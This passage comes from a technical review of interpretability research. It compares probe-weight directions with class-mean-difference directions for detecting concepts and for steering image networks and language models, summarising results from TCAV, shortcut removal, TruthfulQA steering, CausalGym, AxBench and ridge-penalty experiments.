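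Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda trained a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a boundary with a wide margin, and a sparse method that favours using few channels. Channels without an added signal ranked above channels with one only when the signal was weak, and even then those without one seldom reached the top ten. Testing each channel separately also produced false positives, but these occurred when the signal was strong. The researchers conclude that classifier weights are sometimes a reliable proxy for the signal.

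This is evidence against the idea that classifier weights are always misleading, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants a direction. The average cosine between the SVM's weights and the added signal was 0.66, an angle of about 49 degrees. Many small errors can add up to a large angle without putting any wrong channel in the top ten. Comparing whole channels raised the cosine to 0.84, but this comparison averaged the absolute values of the weights, so it ignored wrong signs. Two lists of non-negative numbers also tend to have a high cosine anyway.

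It is also odd that a stronger signal helped, because doubling δ doubles Σ⁻¹δ without changing its direction. The likely reason is a shortage of data. Each trial had about 38,000 numbers (38 channels at 1,001 time points), and only 116 trials remained after cleaning. An SVM's weights are a weighted sum of the training examples, and a strong enough signal dominates that sum.

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that they didn't vary the noise correlations between channels, which determine the tilt in the theory. They also say it is hard to tell whether a real dataset resembles their easy or difficult cases.

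### The rotating distractor

Researchers who study image networks call an estimated concept direction a *concept activation vector*. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original method trains a linear SVM to separate the activations of images that show the concept from those of other images, and uses the SVM's weights as the vector. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that logistic regression could separate the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts tested, so, as in language models, the trained directions depend on more than the means and the covariance.

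In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction between filters and patterns to these vectors. They compared a "pattern" direction with the directions from four kinds of linear classifier: SVM, logistic, ridge and lasso (a sparse version of least squares). For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is exactly the mean difference.

They began with a simulation in two dimensions. The concept adds (1, 0) to the activation. Both entries also contain independent noise with variance σ², and a distractor with variance 1 varies along (sin τ, cos τ). Changing τ rotates the distractor while the concept stays where it is. The weights that separate the classes with the least variance are

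w ∝ (σ² + cos²τ, −sin τ cos τ),

which is the discriminant direction for this covariance. If the distractor is parallel or perpendicular to the concept, the second entry is zero and w points along the concept. At τ = 45°, w is tilted away from the concept by 18 degrees if σ = 1 and by 44 degrees if σ = 0.1. The tilt is larger when there is less background noise, because the distractor then accounts for more of the total and cancelling it is worth more.

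The mean difference stayed on (1, 0) as the distractor rotated, while the classifier direction moved away from it. In a version with 1,024 dimensions and 100 more distractors, the mean difference again stayed close to the concept direction, but the SVM direction did not. These simulations confirm the theory but don't test whether real networks meet its assumptions, because the distractors were constructed to be independent of the label.

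### Planted timestamps, brighter X-rays and synthetic birds

For real networks, Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in three sets of images:

- They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions.
- They brightened 20% of the images in one age group in a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands.
- They generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. All other parts were random.

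They could then produce the same image with and without the concept, run both through the network, and subtract one activation from the other to get the true displacement for that image. They scored each estimated direction by its average cosine with these displacements. They also used AUROC to measure how well each direction separated images with the concept from images without it.

In all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, and for all three planted concepts, the mean difference was closer than the SVM direction to the true displacement. The SVM direction was generally better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The same trade-off appeared in the other convolutional networks tested.

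Rescaling the entries of the activation before training brought the classifier directions closer to the true concept direction, though not as close as the mean difference. The classifier's error was also larger in entries with higher variance, while the error of the mean difference showed no such trend. Both results fit the explanation that the inverse covariance causes the divergence.

Wrong labels also affected the mean difference less. As Pahde and colleagues labelled more clean images as having a timestamp, the classifier directions deteriorated quickly, while the direction of the mean difference hardly changed. If a random share p of the "timestamp" images have no timestamp, the mean difference becomes (1 − p)δ on average, which is shorter but points the same way. Some newer methods use the mean difference by default partly because it is robust. *ConEx* (2026), which maps where an image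 classifier uses a concept, cites earlier evidence that the mean difference withstands perturbations better than an SVM.

However, the alignment test favours the mean difference by design, because the target is an average displacement, which class averages estimate directly when the experimenter plants the concept at random. The experiment also shows that the classifier directions diverge from the target in trained networks, and that the mean difference is accurate with realistic amounts of data.

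The result also may not extend to concepts such as honesty. An experimenter can add a timestamp to an image or remove it without changing anything else, but nobody can edit a text's honesty so cleanly. VGG16 and the other networks are also far smaller than current language models. The "true direction" here is the displacement that the concept causes in the activation. Later layers may respond to only part of that displacement, so a vector's high cosine with it doesn't show that adding the vector is the best way to change the output.

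### Finding sensitivity where there is none

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) tests whether a network's decisions depend on a concept. For each image, it takes the inner product of the concept direction and the gradient of a class's score with respect to the activation. A positive result means that a small push toward the concept would raise the class's score for that image. The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive result, and a score near 0.5 means that the concept has little influence.

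The gradient is a scoring function, so we should multiply it by a displacement. The usual method multiplies it by classifier weights instead, and Pahde and colleagues show with a two-dimensional example how this can go wrong. A linear network scores its class with weights (1, −1), and the concept lies along (1, 1). Their inner product is zero, so adding the concept doesn't change the network's decision.

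Now suppose both entries have noise of variance 1 and a distractor adds variance 1 to the second. The discriminant direction for the concept is then (2, 1), and its inner product with the network's weights is +1. The gradient of a linear network is the same for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the highest possible. If the distractor affects the first entry instead, the discriminant direction is (1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the TCAV score is 0. The concept has no effect on the network's output in either case, but the TCAV scores indicate a strong positive influence in the first and a strong negative influence in the second.

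Because TCAV counts only signs, a tiny sampling error in the mean difference can also push the score of a linear network to 0 or 1. The standard procedure of repeating the estimate with different random sets of images helps, because the errors go in both directions. Repetition doesn't help the classifier, because its tilt is much the same every time.

The synthetic birds allow the opposite test, because a network that classifies them correctly has to use the part that defines each class. Pahde and colleagues measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5, a distance that can be at most 0.5. The mean difference reached this maximum in VGG16 and in EfficientNet-B0, a newer convolutional network, while the classifier directions scored lower. Most of the classifiers were still more than 90% accurate on new images, so they detected the concepts well but gave misleading measurements of sensitivity.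 For some images of wings, the SVM direction in VGG16 even showed a negative influence when the true influence was positive.

In ResNet18, another convolutional network, every direction achieved a perfect score. Pahde and colleagues think this is because the network's sensitivity to the concept was spread over the whole image, so noise in irrelevant regions mattered less. The measure also ignores the sign of the influence, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a direction points the right way. Nicolson et al. (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, built another synthetic image dataset, Elements, in which the relationship between concepts and classes is known, so that others can run similar tests.

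### Removing a shortcut

A network trained on the altered skin images can learn to use the timestamp as evidence of melanoma, which is called a *shortcut*. Pahde and colleagues tried to remove such shortcuts by training the network further with a penalty on (gᵀh)², where g is the gradient of its output and h is the estimated direction of the timestamp. If h is correct, the penalty reaches zero only when the network stops responding to the timestamp.

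If h is wrong, the network can still use the shortcut without being penalised. Suppose the timestamp lies along (1, 0), but we penalise the classifier direction (5, −4) from the earlier example. A network with output weights (4, 5) pays no penalty, because 5·4 − 4·5 = 0, yet a timestamp still raises its output by 4.

To test the correction, they printed timestamps on all the test images and measured accuracy. They also used an explanation method to estimate *artifact relevance*, the share of the network's decision that came from the region with the timestamp. In VGG16, artifact relevance was 0.62 before the correction, between 0.54 and 0.60 after correction with a classifier direction, and 0.26 with the mean difference. Accuracy on the timestamped images rose from 0.28 to at most 0.37 with a classifier direction and to 0.69 with the mean difference. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly,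 from 0.82 to 0.80.

The gap was much smaller in the other networks. The table gives the results for the planted timestamp. For each measure, it shows the result from the best of the four classifier directions.

| Network | Measure | Uncorrected | Best classifier | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Accuracy with timestamps | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| | Artifact relevance | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
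| ResNet50 | Accuracy with timestamps | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| | Artifact relevance | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Accuracy with timestamps | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| | Artifact relevance | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Vision Transformer | Accuracy with timestamps | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| | Artifact relevance | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the Vision Transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions, the mean difference had essentially no advantage over logistic regression. Even in VGG16, logistic regression did better on one measure, the TCAV score for the true timestamp displacement. After correction with the logistic direction, this score was 0.07 away from the value indicating no influence, compared with 0.10 after correction with the mean difference and 0.14 without correction.

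Results on the brightened X-rays were more mixed. In VGG16, the SVM direction raised accuracy on brightened images from 0.50 to 0.70, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 0.78 to 0.69. With the mean difference, accuracy reached 0.75 on brightened images and stayed at 0.78 on unaltered ones.

ResNet18 was an exception in an earlier version of *Navigating Neural Space*, where the mean difference reached only 0.67 on brightened X-rays and logistic regression reached 0.74. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other useful signals may be correlated with the direction of the brightness change. On the timestamped skin images, the mean difference raised ResNet18's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the best classifier. But accuracy on clean images fell from 0.84 to 0.76, and artifact relevance fell only from 0.30 to 0.28, compared with 0.29 for the classifiers.

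The size of the advantage also depends on how the network was trained. In the earlier version, EfficientNet-B0 reached 0.61 on brightened X-rays with the mean difference and at most 0.50 with a classifier direction. In the 2025 version, which used different training settings, the mean difference and the two best classifiers all reached 0.75.

Pahde and colleagues also corrected networks for real artifacts in the skin images, such as band-aids. In VGG16, correcting with the mean difference lowered the relevance of the band-aid from 0.51 to 0.31, while correcting with the classifiers lowered it to between 0.43 and 0.50. Accuracy on images with a band-aid pasted in was similar, at 0.79 for the mean difference and 0.76 to 0.78 for the classifiers.

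Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier directions for deciding whether a concept is present. Their example is the *concept bottleneck model*, which replaces an activation with one score per concept and trains a second linear classifier on those scores. The scores must separate the images well, but the directions can differ from the true displacements because the model never adds a concept to an activation.

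## Steering language models with one direction or the other

Researchers rarely know the true direction of a concept in a language model, so they test a candidate direction by adding it to the activation and measuring how the output changes. They also must choose how far to push along each direction, and this choice affects most comparisons between trained probes and mean differences.

### Inference-time intervention

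In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer), they trained a logistic probe to tell true answers from false ones. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and added a vector to each of these heads' outputs at every token during generation. The vector's length was α times the standard deviation of the head's output along the chosen direction.

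The main score multiplies a rating for truthfulness by one for informativeness, so a model can't do well by always answering "I have no comment". The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% when steering along a random direction, 34.8% along the probe's weights and 42.3% along the mean difference.

They searched for the best α separately for each direction. The mean difference could be applied more strongly, but at its best strength it also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more, with a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe's weights. We therefore know the best result for each direction, but not how the two compare when they change those predictions by the same amount.

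The same α also moves the activation different distances along the two directions. In the example with the interfering feature, the standard deviation over all examples is 2.4 along the mean difference and 1.3 along the discriminant direction, so the same α moves the activation 1.9 times as far along the mean difference.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an intervention that has no strength setting. It reflects each activation across the plane perpendicular to the chosen direction. Using the mean difference as that direction again influenced the output most. But a reflection moves an activation by twice its distance from the plane, so it still makes larger changes along directions with more variance.

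### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark computed directions from datasets such as statements about cities, then tested them on Spanish–English translation statements. Their prompt contained two translation statements, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third for the model to label. They added each direction to the activations at the end of the third statement, in layers where swapping activations between a true and a false statement had changed the model's answer.

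To measure the effect, they took the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE and averaged this difference, PD, over many statements. The *normalised indirect effect* (NIE) of pushing false statements towards true is

NIE = (PD for steered false statements − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements).

Suppose PD is −0.5 for false statements and 0.7 for true ones, and steering raises it to 0.4 for the false ones. The NIE is then 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. An NIE of 0 means steering did not change PD, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. To make the model label true statements FALSE, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the vector from the model's activations on those statements and used the corresponding formula.

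In each cell of the table, the first number is the NIE for false to true, and the second is for true to false.

| Source of the direction | 13B, mean difference | 13B, logistic | 70B, mean difference | 70B, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.58, 0.89 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.95 | 0.61, 1.00 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.67, 1.01 | 0.61, 0.96 |
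| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.66, 1.03 | 0.54, 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.68, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.46 |

In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean-difference direction had a much larger effect than the logistic direction for every dataset. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two directions had nearly equal effects when computed from true and false statements, and the logistic direction was slightly better at turning true into false for both sets of cities.

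The steering effect also depended heavily on the choice of training statements. In the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones lowered the false-to-true effect of the mean difference from 0.71 to 0.26, although it made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements.

### Part of the gap may be length

Marks and Tegmark chose the length of each vector using the probe it came from. They scaled the vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe score as the average true statement. For the mean difference, this gives δ itself. For a logistic probe with weights w, we need a multiple cw that satisfies wᵀ(cw) = wᵀδ, so the vector is

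(wᵀδ / wᵀw) w.

This is the projection of δ onto w. Its length is the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is never longer than δ. When w is the discriminant direction, the projection is 78% as long as δ in the example with the interfering feature and a sixteenth as long in the example with the small but consistent difference.

Whether it is fair to compare δ with its projection onto the logistic direction w depends on the later layers. If they use a linear readout along w, δ and its projection raise the score equally, because projecting onto w leaves the inner product with w unchanged. If the readout points along δ instead, the projection has only cos²θ times the effect of δ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. One factor of cos θ comes from the projection's different direction, and the other from its shorter length.

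The 13B result for cities shows how much this might matter. The logistic vector had a false-to-true NIE of 0.13, which is 17% of the mean difference's 0.77. If the readout were along δ, an angle of 66 degrees between the two vectors would explain the whole gap. Lengthening the logistic vector to match δ would then raise its NIE to about 0.32. These figures are only illustrative, because the readout is unknown and probabilities don't respond linearly to a push. But they suggest that much of the measured gap could come from length, though a real difference between the directions would remain.

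The scaling rule also makes the 70B result ambiguous. The two directions may be closer together in the larger model, or its readout may be closer to the probe's weights.

### Directions from merely likely text

The last row of the table comes from a dataset of 10,000 texts that make no factual claims. Each text ends with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely one, according to LLaMA-13B. Probes trained on these texts detect truth poorly, and on some datasets they do worse than chance. Puzzlingly, the mean difference from the same texts had a false-to-true effect of 0.70 in the 13B model and 0.68 in the 70B model, close to the effects of directions computed from true and false statements.

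Marks and Tegmark leave this question open, but they point out that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish test statements. A vector that only raises the model's estimate of a statement's probability may therefore be enough to change the label. The correlation is −0.89 in the negated statements ("The Spanish word … does not mean …"), so steering on those would help to show whether the vector represents truth or probability. Without that test, a high NIE on the Spanish statements is weak evidence that a vector represents truth in particular.

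### Grammar in the Pythia models

The mean difference isn't always the better choice. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 29 grammatical tasks. Each task has pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They ran the model on one sentence, with activation x₁, but replaced its component along a direction a of length one with the component from the other sentence, x₂:

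x₁ + (aᵀx₂ − aᵀx₁)a.

If the model uses this direction for the feature, it should now favour "are". The effect is measured by how far the log-odds between the two words move towards the other sentence's word. A change of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. Arora and colleagues computed each direction from 400 examples, used the most effective token position in each layer, and averaged the results over layers and tasks.

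| Model | Logistic probe | Mean difference | Discriminant direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.70 | 2.12 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-1B | 3.66 | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

The logistic probe beat the mean difference in all nine models, but its lead varied by task. In Pythia-31M, the probe scored 1.74 and the mean difference scored 0.52 on choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, while both scored 4.17 on one task about missing objects.

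A confounded feature probably doesn't explain the probe's lead. Both sentences of every pair are in the training data, so anything they share cancels out of the mean difference. More likely, the later layers respond to only part of the displacement that the feature causes, and the probe happens to weight that part more heavily.

The discriminant direction did little better than a random one. The swap may be partly responsible. On average, it moves the activation from one class to the other by (aᵀδ)a, the projection of δ onto the direction a, so it hardly changes the activation when a is nearly perpendicular to δ. We expect the discriminant direction to be nearly perpendicular here, because Arora and colleagues inverted the covariance of only 400 examples, and the activations of sentences built from templates vary very little along many directions.

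If the later layers of the Pythia models read the feature linearly with the estimated discriminant weights, swapping along those weights would work as well as swapping along δ, for the same reason as with Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule. Swapping along the weights worked far worse, so the later layers don't seem to read the feature that way.

Arora and colleagues also used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to make the swap succeed. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS scored 9.95, about three times as high as the probe or the mean difference. But DAS can make a model produce arbitrary words. To correct for this, they repeated the test with "dog" and "give" as the two answers and subtracted the effect. DAS then scored 2.48, below the mean difference at 2.85 and the probe at 3.79.

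### Five hundred concepts in Gemma

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detection and steering on 500 concepts in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training texts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained the concept and Gemma wrote the others, so the two classes also differ in authorship.

The mean difference and the logistic probe detected concepts equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. In theory, the probe should do better when the test data resemble the training data, but here the training set was small and the test set also included harder texts, such as ones that used a related word in a different sense.

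To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each direction while the model followed ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098, and the mean difference scored higher in all four layers tested. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored far higher than either, at 0.894.

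They gave every direction a length of one and tried 14 strengths for each concept. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and evaluated it on the other half. This is fairer than using one strength for everything, but the strengths were multiples of the highest score that the test texts reached along the direction. Such scores tend to be small if the activations vary little in that direction, so the probe's pushes may have been shorter and its best strength may have been outside the range.

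In one case on the same benchmark, much better detection didn't improve steering. Wu and colleagues first used the sparse autoencoder feature whose description matched each concept, and the average AUROC was 0.695. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept in the training texts raised the AUROC to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since shown in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoder features can steer almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method on AxBench if researchers select and label them differently.

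For image models, *SwordBench* (2026) reports that directions computed from simple statistics often steered better on the simpler datasets despite lower detection scores.

### Seven behaviours of a chat model

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give another argument for the mean difference. Given pairs of activations with and without a behaviour, adding the mean difference to every activation without it brings the pairs closer together in mean squared distance than adding any other single vector, because an average minimises squared error. This is true under every inner product, but the argument covers only the activations and not how the later layers respond to them.

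They then tested seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth seeking, in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the probability of the answer that showed the behaviour. Averaged over the seven behaviours, this probability was 71% after adding the mean difference and 56% after adding the classifier's vector. Subtracting the vectors gave 23% and 33%, respectively, so the mean difference was more effective whether added or subtracted.

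The difference in length is a likely cause. Im and Li found that the two vectors had similar directions but the classifier's was much shorter. Following Li and colleagues, they had set its length to one standard deviation of the activations along it. For two balanced classes that separate cleanly, this is only about half the distance between the class means. They chose the best multiplier for each vector on separate questions, but the largest they tried was 3. At that multiplier, the classifier's vector would shift activations by about one and a half times the distance between the means, compared with three times for the mean difference.

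The results for free-form answers were mixed. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, and Im and Li compared the ratings after adding and after subtracting each vector once. The mean difference produced the larger change for four behaviours and the classifier for three. For corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the classifier changed the rating by 7.58 points and the mean difference by 2.28. The classifier's average change was larger, at 1.65 points compared with 1.09, only because of this result.

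Im and Li also looked separately at multiple-choice questions where the model already preferred the intended answer. Adding the mean difference made that answer 7 to 53 percentage points less likely across all seven behaviours, while adding the classifier's vector made it 1 to 12 points more likely. Belrose's theorem rules out the drop from the mean difference for a fixed linear readout that detects the behaviour, so the linear account fails here. The mean difference may have pushed these activations too far, since they already resembled the examples with the behaviour. If so, adding a smaller multiple of it would have lowered the answer's probability less.

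### When mean-difference steering is unreliable

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines mean-difference steering in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For many behaviours, steering has the intended effect on average, but it has little effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others.

Before steering, a researcher can check both of the thesis's predictors, agreement between the training pairs and separation of the classes. If the individual differences point in different directions, their average may describe few of the examples well.

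Seven types of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. The thesis concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours. A probe's weights would have the same limitation as the mean difference, because they are also a single fixed vector.

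### Two members of a larger family

Varying the ridge penalty gives a range of directions between the classifier and the mean difference, so testing one direction of each kind can give a misleading answer about which kind steers better. In CausalGym, for example, Arora and colleagues chose the penalty on their probes by its effect on steering.

In Pythia-70M, the unpenalised probe scored 1.72 and the mean difference scored 2.12. The probe's score rose to 1.87 with a penalty coefficient of 1 and to 2.70 with a coefficient of 1,000, then fell to 2.57 at 10,000. Testing only the unpenalised probe would have suggested that the mean difference steers better, but the tuned probe outscored the mean difference.

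In Pythia-14M, the probe's score rose from 0.85 without a penalty to a peak of 1.18 with a penalty coefficient of 10, then fell to 1.05 at 10,000. As the theory predicts, the most heavily penalised probe had almost the same effect as the mean difference, which scored 1.04. The penalty scores come from a separate set of sentences, so small differences aren't meaningful. Arora and colleagues did not determine why the penalty helped.

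Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a similar peak for a numerical concept, birth year. They used linear regression to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations on 8,000 names. They then swapped the component along the regression direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed accordingly. Without a ridge penalty, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalty reduced it to 7.1, and larger penalties raised it again. As the penalty grows, the regression direction approaches the direction of the covariance between activation and birth year, which is the numerical counterpart of the mean difference.

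Emneby and colleagues trained a direction on the outcome of the swap, and it reached an error of 6.4. The best ridge direction was 26 degrees from this trained direction, while the unpenalised direction was 85 degrees from it. Length again contributes to the result, because the variance was 3.83 along the best ridge direction and 0.021 along the unpenalised one. A typical swap therefore moved the activation about one-thirteenth as far along the unpenalised direction.

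Overfitting can't fully explain why steering with the unpenalised probe failed. In a small transformer trained on a simple random process, that probe's squared error on held-out data was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet steering with it had almost no effect.

Comparing two fixed directions can't show whether a direction between them works better than both. If the pushes also differ in length or side effects, we can't tell how much of the result comes from direction. Sadeghi and Becker address both problems by testing a range of directions while holding the side effect constant.

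## Tests of the directions between the classifier and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions in each of three instruction-tuned models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. One was the mean difference δ, and the other 13 came from the ridge family (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ. They varied λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per entry of the activation. At λ = τ, λI adds as much variance in every direction as the activations have on average.

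For truthfulness, they paired the TruthfulQA questions with reference answers labelled true or false. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, half of them positive. They computed the directions from half of each dataset, at a layer a little less than halfway through the model, and tested them on the other half.

They measured detection by the AUROC of the score at the last token. They measured steering on truthfulness by how much a push raised the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. To measure steering on sentiment, they cut each review off after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

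### Holding the side effect constant

Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disrupted unrelated text equally. To measure the disruption, they ran each model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, with and without a push along the direction, and averaged the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions. They call this average the side effect, K.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, derive what such a budget holds constant. For a small push of length c along v, the side effect is about ½c²vᵀFv, where F is an output-sensitivity matrix like the one Wang and colleagues used. A push that uses up a budget K therefore changes the behaviour by about

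√(2K) · gᵀv / √(vᵀFv),

where g is the gradient of the behaviour. Making v longer doesn't change this value, so the comparison depends only on direction. For example, suppose two pushes of equal length have the same effect on the behaviour, but one has four times the side effect of the other. At equal side effects, the more disruptive push can be only half as long, so it has half the effect.

Sadeghi and Becker set the budget for each model and concept to the K of a modest push along δ. These budgets ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The exact level matters little, since the direction that steered best always had λ of at least 3τ for budgets from a quarter to four times as large.

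The choice of neutral text could matter more. K is measured only on the next token after an encyclopaedic sentence, so a push that disrupts conversation but does not affect such sentences would seem harmless. Two directions with the same K may also disrupt the test questions by different amounts.

### Detection and steering peak in different places

Each range of λ in the table covers every tested value whose result was within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give steering effects as multiples of the effect of δ. To keep the selection of the best λ from inflating its measured effect, Sadeghi and Becker chose it using one part of the test data and measured its effect using the other.

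| Concept | Model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at the chosen λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

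Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was best with λ between 10τ and 316τ. In all six cases, the best λ for steering was at least about ten times the best λ for detection, so the best steering direction was closer to δ than the best detection direction was.

The results for Gemma show most clearly that a direction can steer a model even when it is almost useless as a detector. Gemma's mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness, but adding it improved the true answer's log-likelihood margin by 0.56 nats, compared with gains of 0.60 nats in Qwen and 0.33 nats in LLaMA.

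For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of δ. No intermediate direction was clearly better than δ. The largest gain, 9.6% in Qwen, was just below the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance.

For sentiment, however, the best detector steered about as well as δ, and an intermediate direction had an effect 27% to 56% larger. Arora et al. and Emneby et al. found similar peaks when they varied the ridge penalty, but here a larger side effect can't explain the gain.

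### Why steering peaks nearer the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tried to predict the steering results from a simple assumption, that the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along δ. A push at an angle θ to δ then has cos θ times the effect of an equally long push along δ. If it also disrupts neutral text less, the budget allows it to be longer. The predicted effect relative to δ is therefore

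(allowed length / allowed length for δ) × cos θ.

Near the detection end of the family, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the budget allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as for δ, too short to make up for the angle. An intermediate direction can do better than δ if the extra length adds more to the effect than the angle takes away. For example, with a cosine of 0.9 and a push 1.3 times as long, the predicted effect is 17% larger.

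The prediction located the steering peak correctly in all six cases. For truthfulness at λ = 10τ, it was almost exact in LLaMA (0.74 predicted, 0.74 measured) and Qwen (0.79 predicted, 0.80 measured). But at 100τ it underestimated the sentiment effect in both LLaMA (1.12 predicted, 1.29 measured) and Qwen (1.19 predicted, 1.51 measured), so the part of the push perpendicular to δ must also have affected sentiment. For Gemma, the prediction was too low throughout, probably because much of Gemma's δ neither detects the concept nor steers, which lowers δ's cosine with every other direction.

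Luo and colleagues ran a separate test in Qwen3-14B on a behaviour close to truthfulness, whether the model resists agreeing with a user who is wrong. They built 320 directions by randomly flipping the sign of each training pair's activation difference before averaging, and compared them at a fixed side effect. Directions with a higher cosine to the mean difference tended to have larger effects (rank correlation 0.94). Only four had a larger effect than the mean difference, and their cosines with it were between 0.80 and 0.93.

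However, Luo and colleagues also tested 320 completely random directions, all almost perpendicular to the mean difference δ. About one in twenty had more than 55% of δ's effect. Their budget was about 0.1 nats, dozens of times larger than Sadeghi and Becker's. At that budget, at least, the part of a push perpendicular to δ can also affect the behaviour.

### Changing the texts, the layer and the operation

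The main experiment used different texts for detection and steering. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from up to 120 words of each review, but steered on prompts with 24 words of review and an added phrase. In a control experiment, they used the steering prompts for both detection and steering.

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was still closer to δ than the best direction for detection was, but most of the advantage of intermediate directions for sentiment disappeared. The effect at the chosen λ, as a multiple of δ's effect, fell from 1.31 to 1.03 in LLaMA, from 1.27 to 0.99 in Gemma and from 1.56 to 1.31 in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ now had 22% to 54% of the effect of δ. At least part of the original gain probably arose because δ came from texts unlike the ones being steered.

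For truthfulness, the same control removed an instruction from the steering prompt and slightly changed the format. This made little difference in LLaMA and Qwen. In Gemma, the effect of δ fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, and the detector (the direction at λ = τ) then steered 1.3 times as well as δ, even though the steering peak was still closer to δ than the detection peak was. We therefore can't tell from the order of the peaks which of the two ends steers better.

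Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the main experiment at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. The order of the peaks was the same in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness in an early layer of LLaMA, where δ did not steer towards truth at all. The 60 combinations share three models and two datasets, so they are not independent tests.

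In Qwen, an intermediate direction beat δ on truthfulness at layers 10 and 12 and from layer 18 upwards, but not clearly at layers 14 and 16, where δ had its strongest effects.

A further test replaced addition with rotation, which turns the activation towards a direction without changing its length. A gate rotates activations more if they point away from the target. In the four cases where rotation could reach the budget, steering again peaked closer to δ than detection did. An intermediate direction beat δ on truthfulness by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen.

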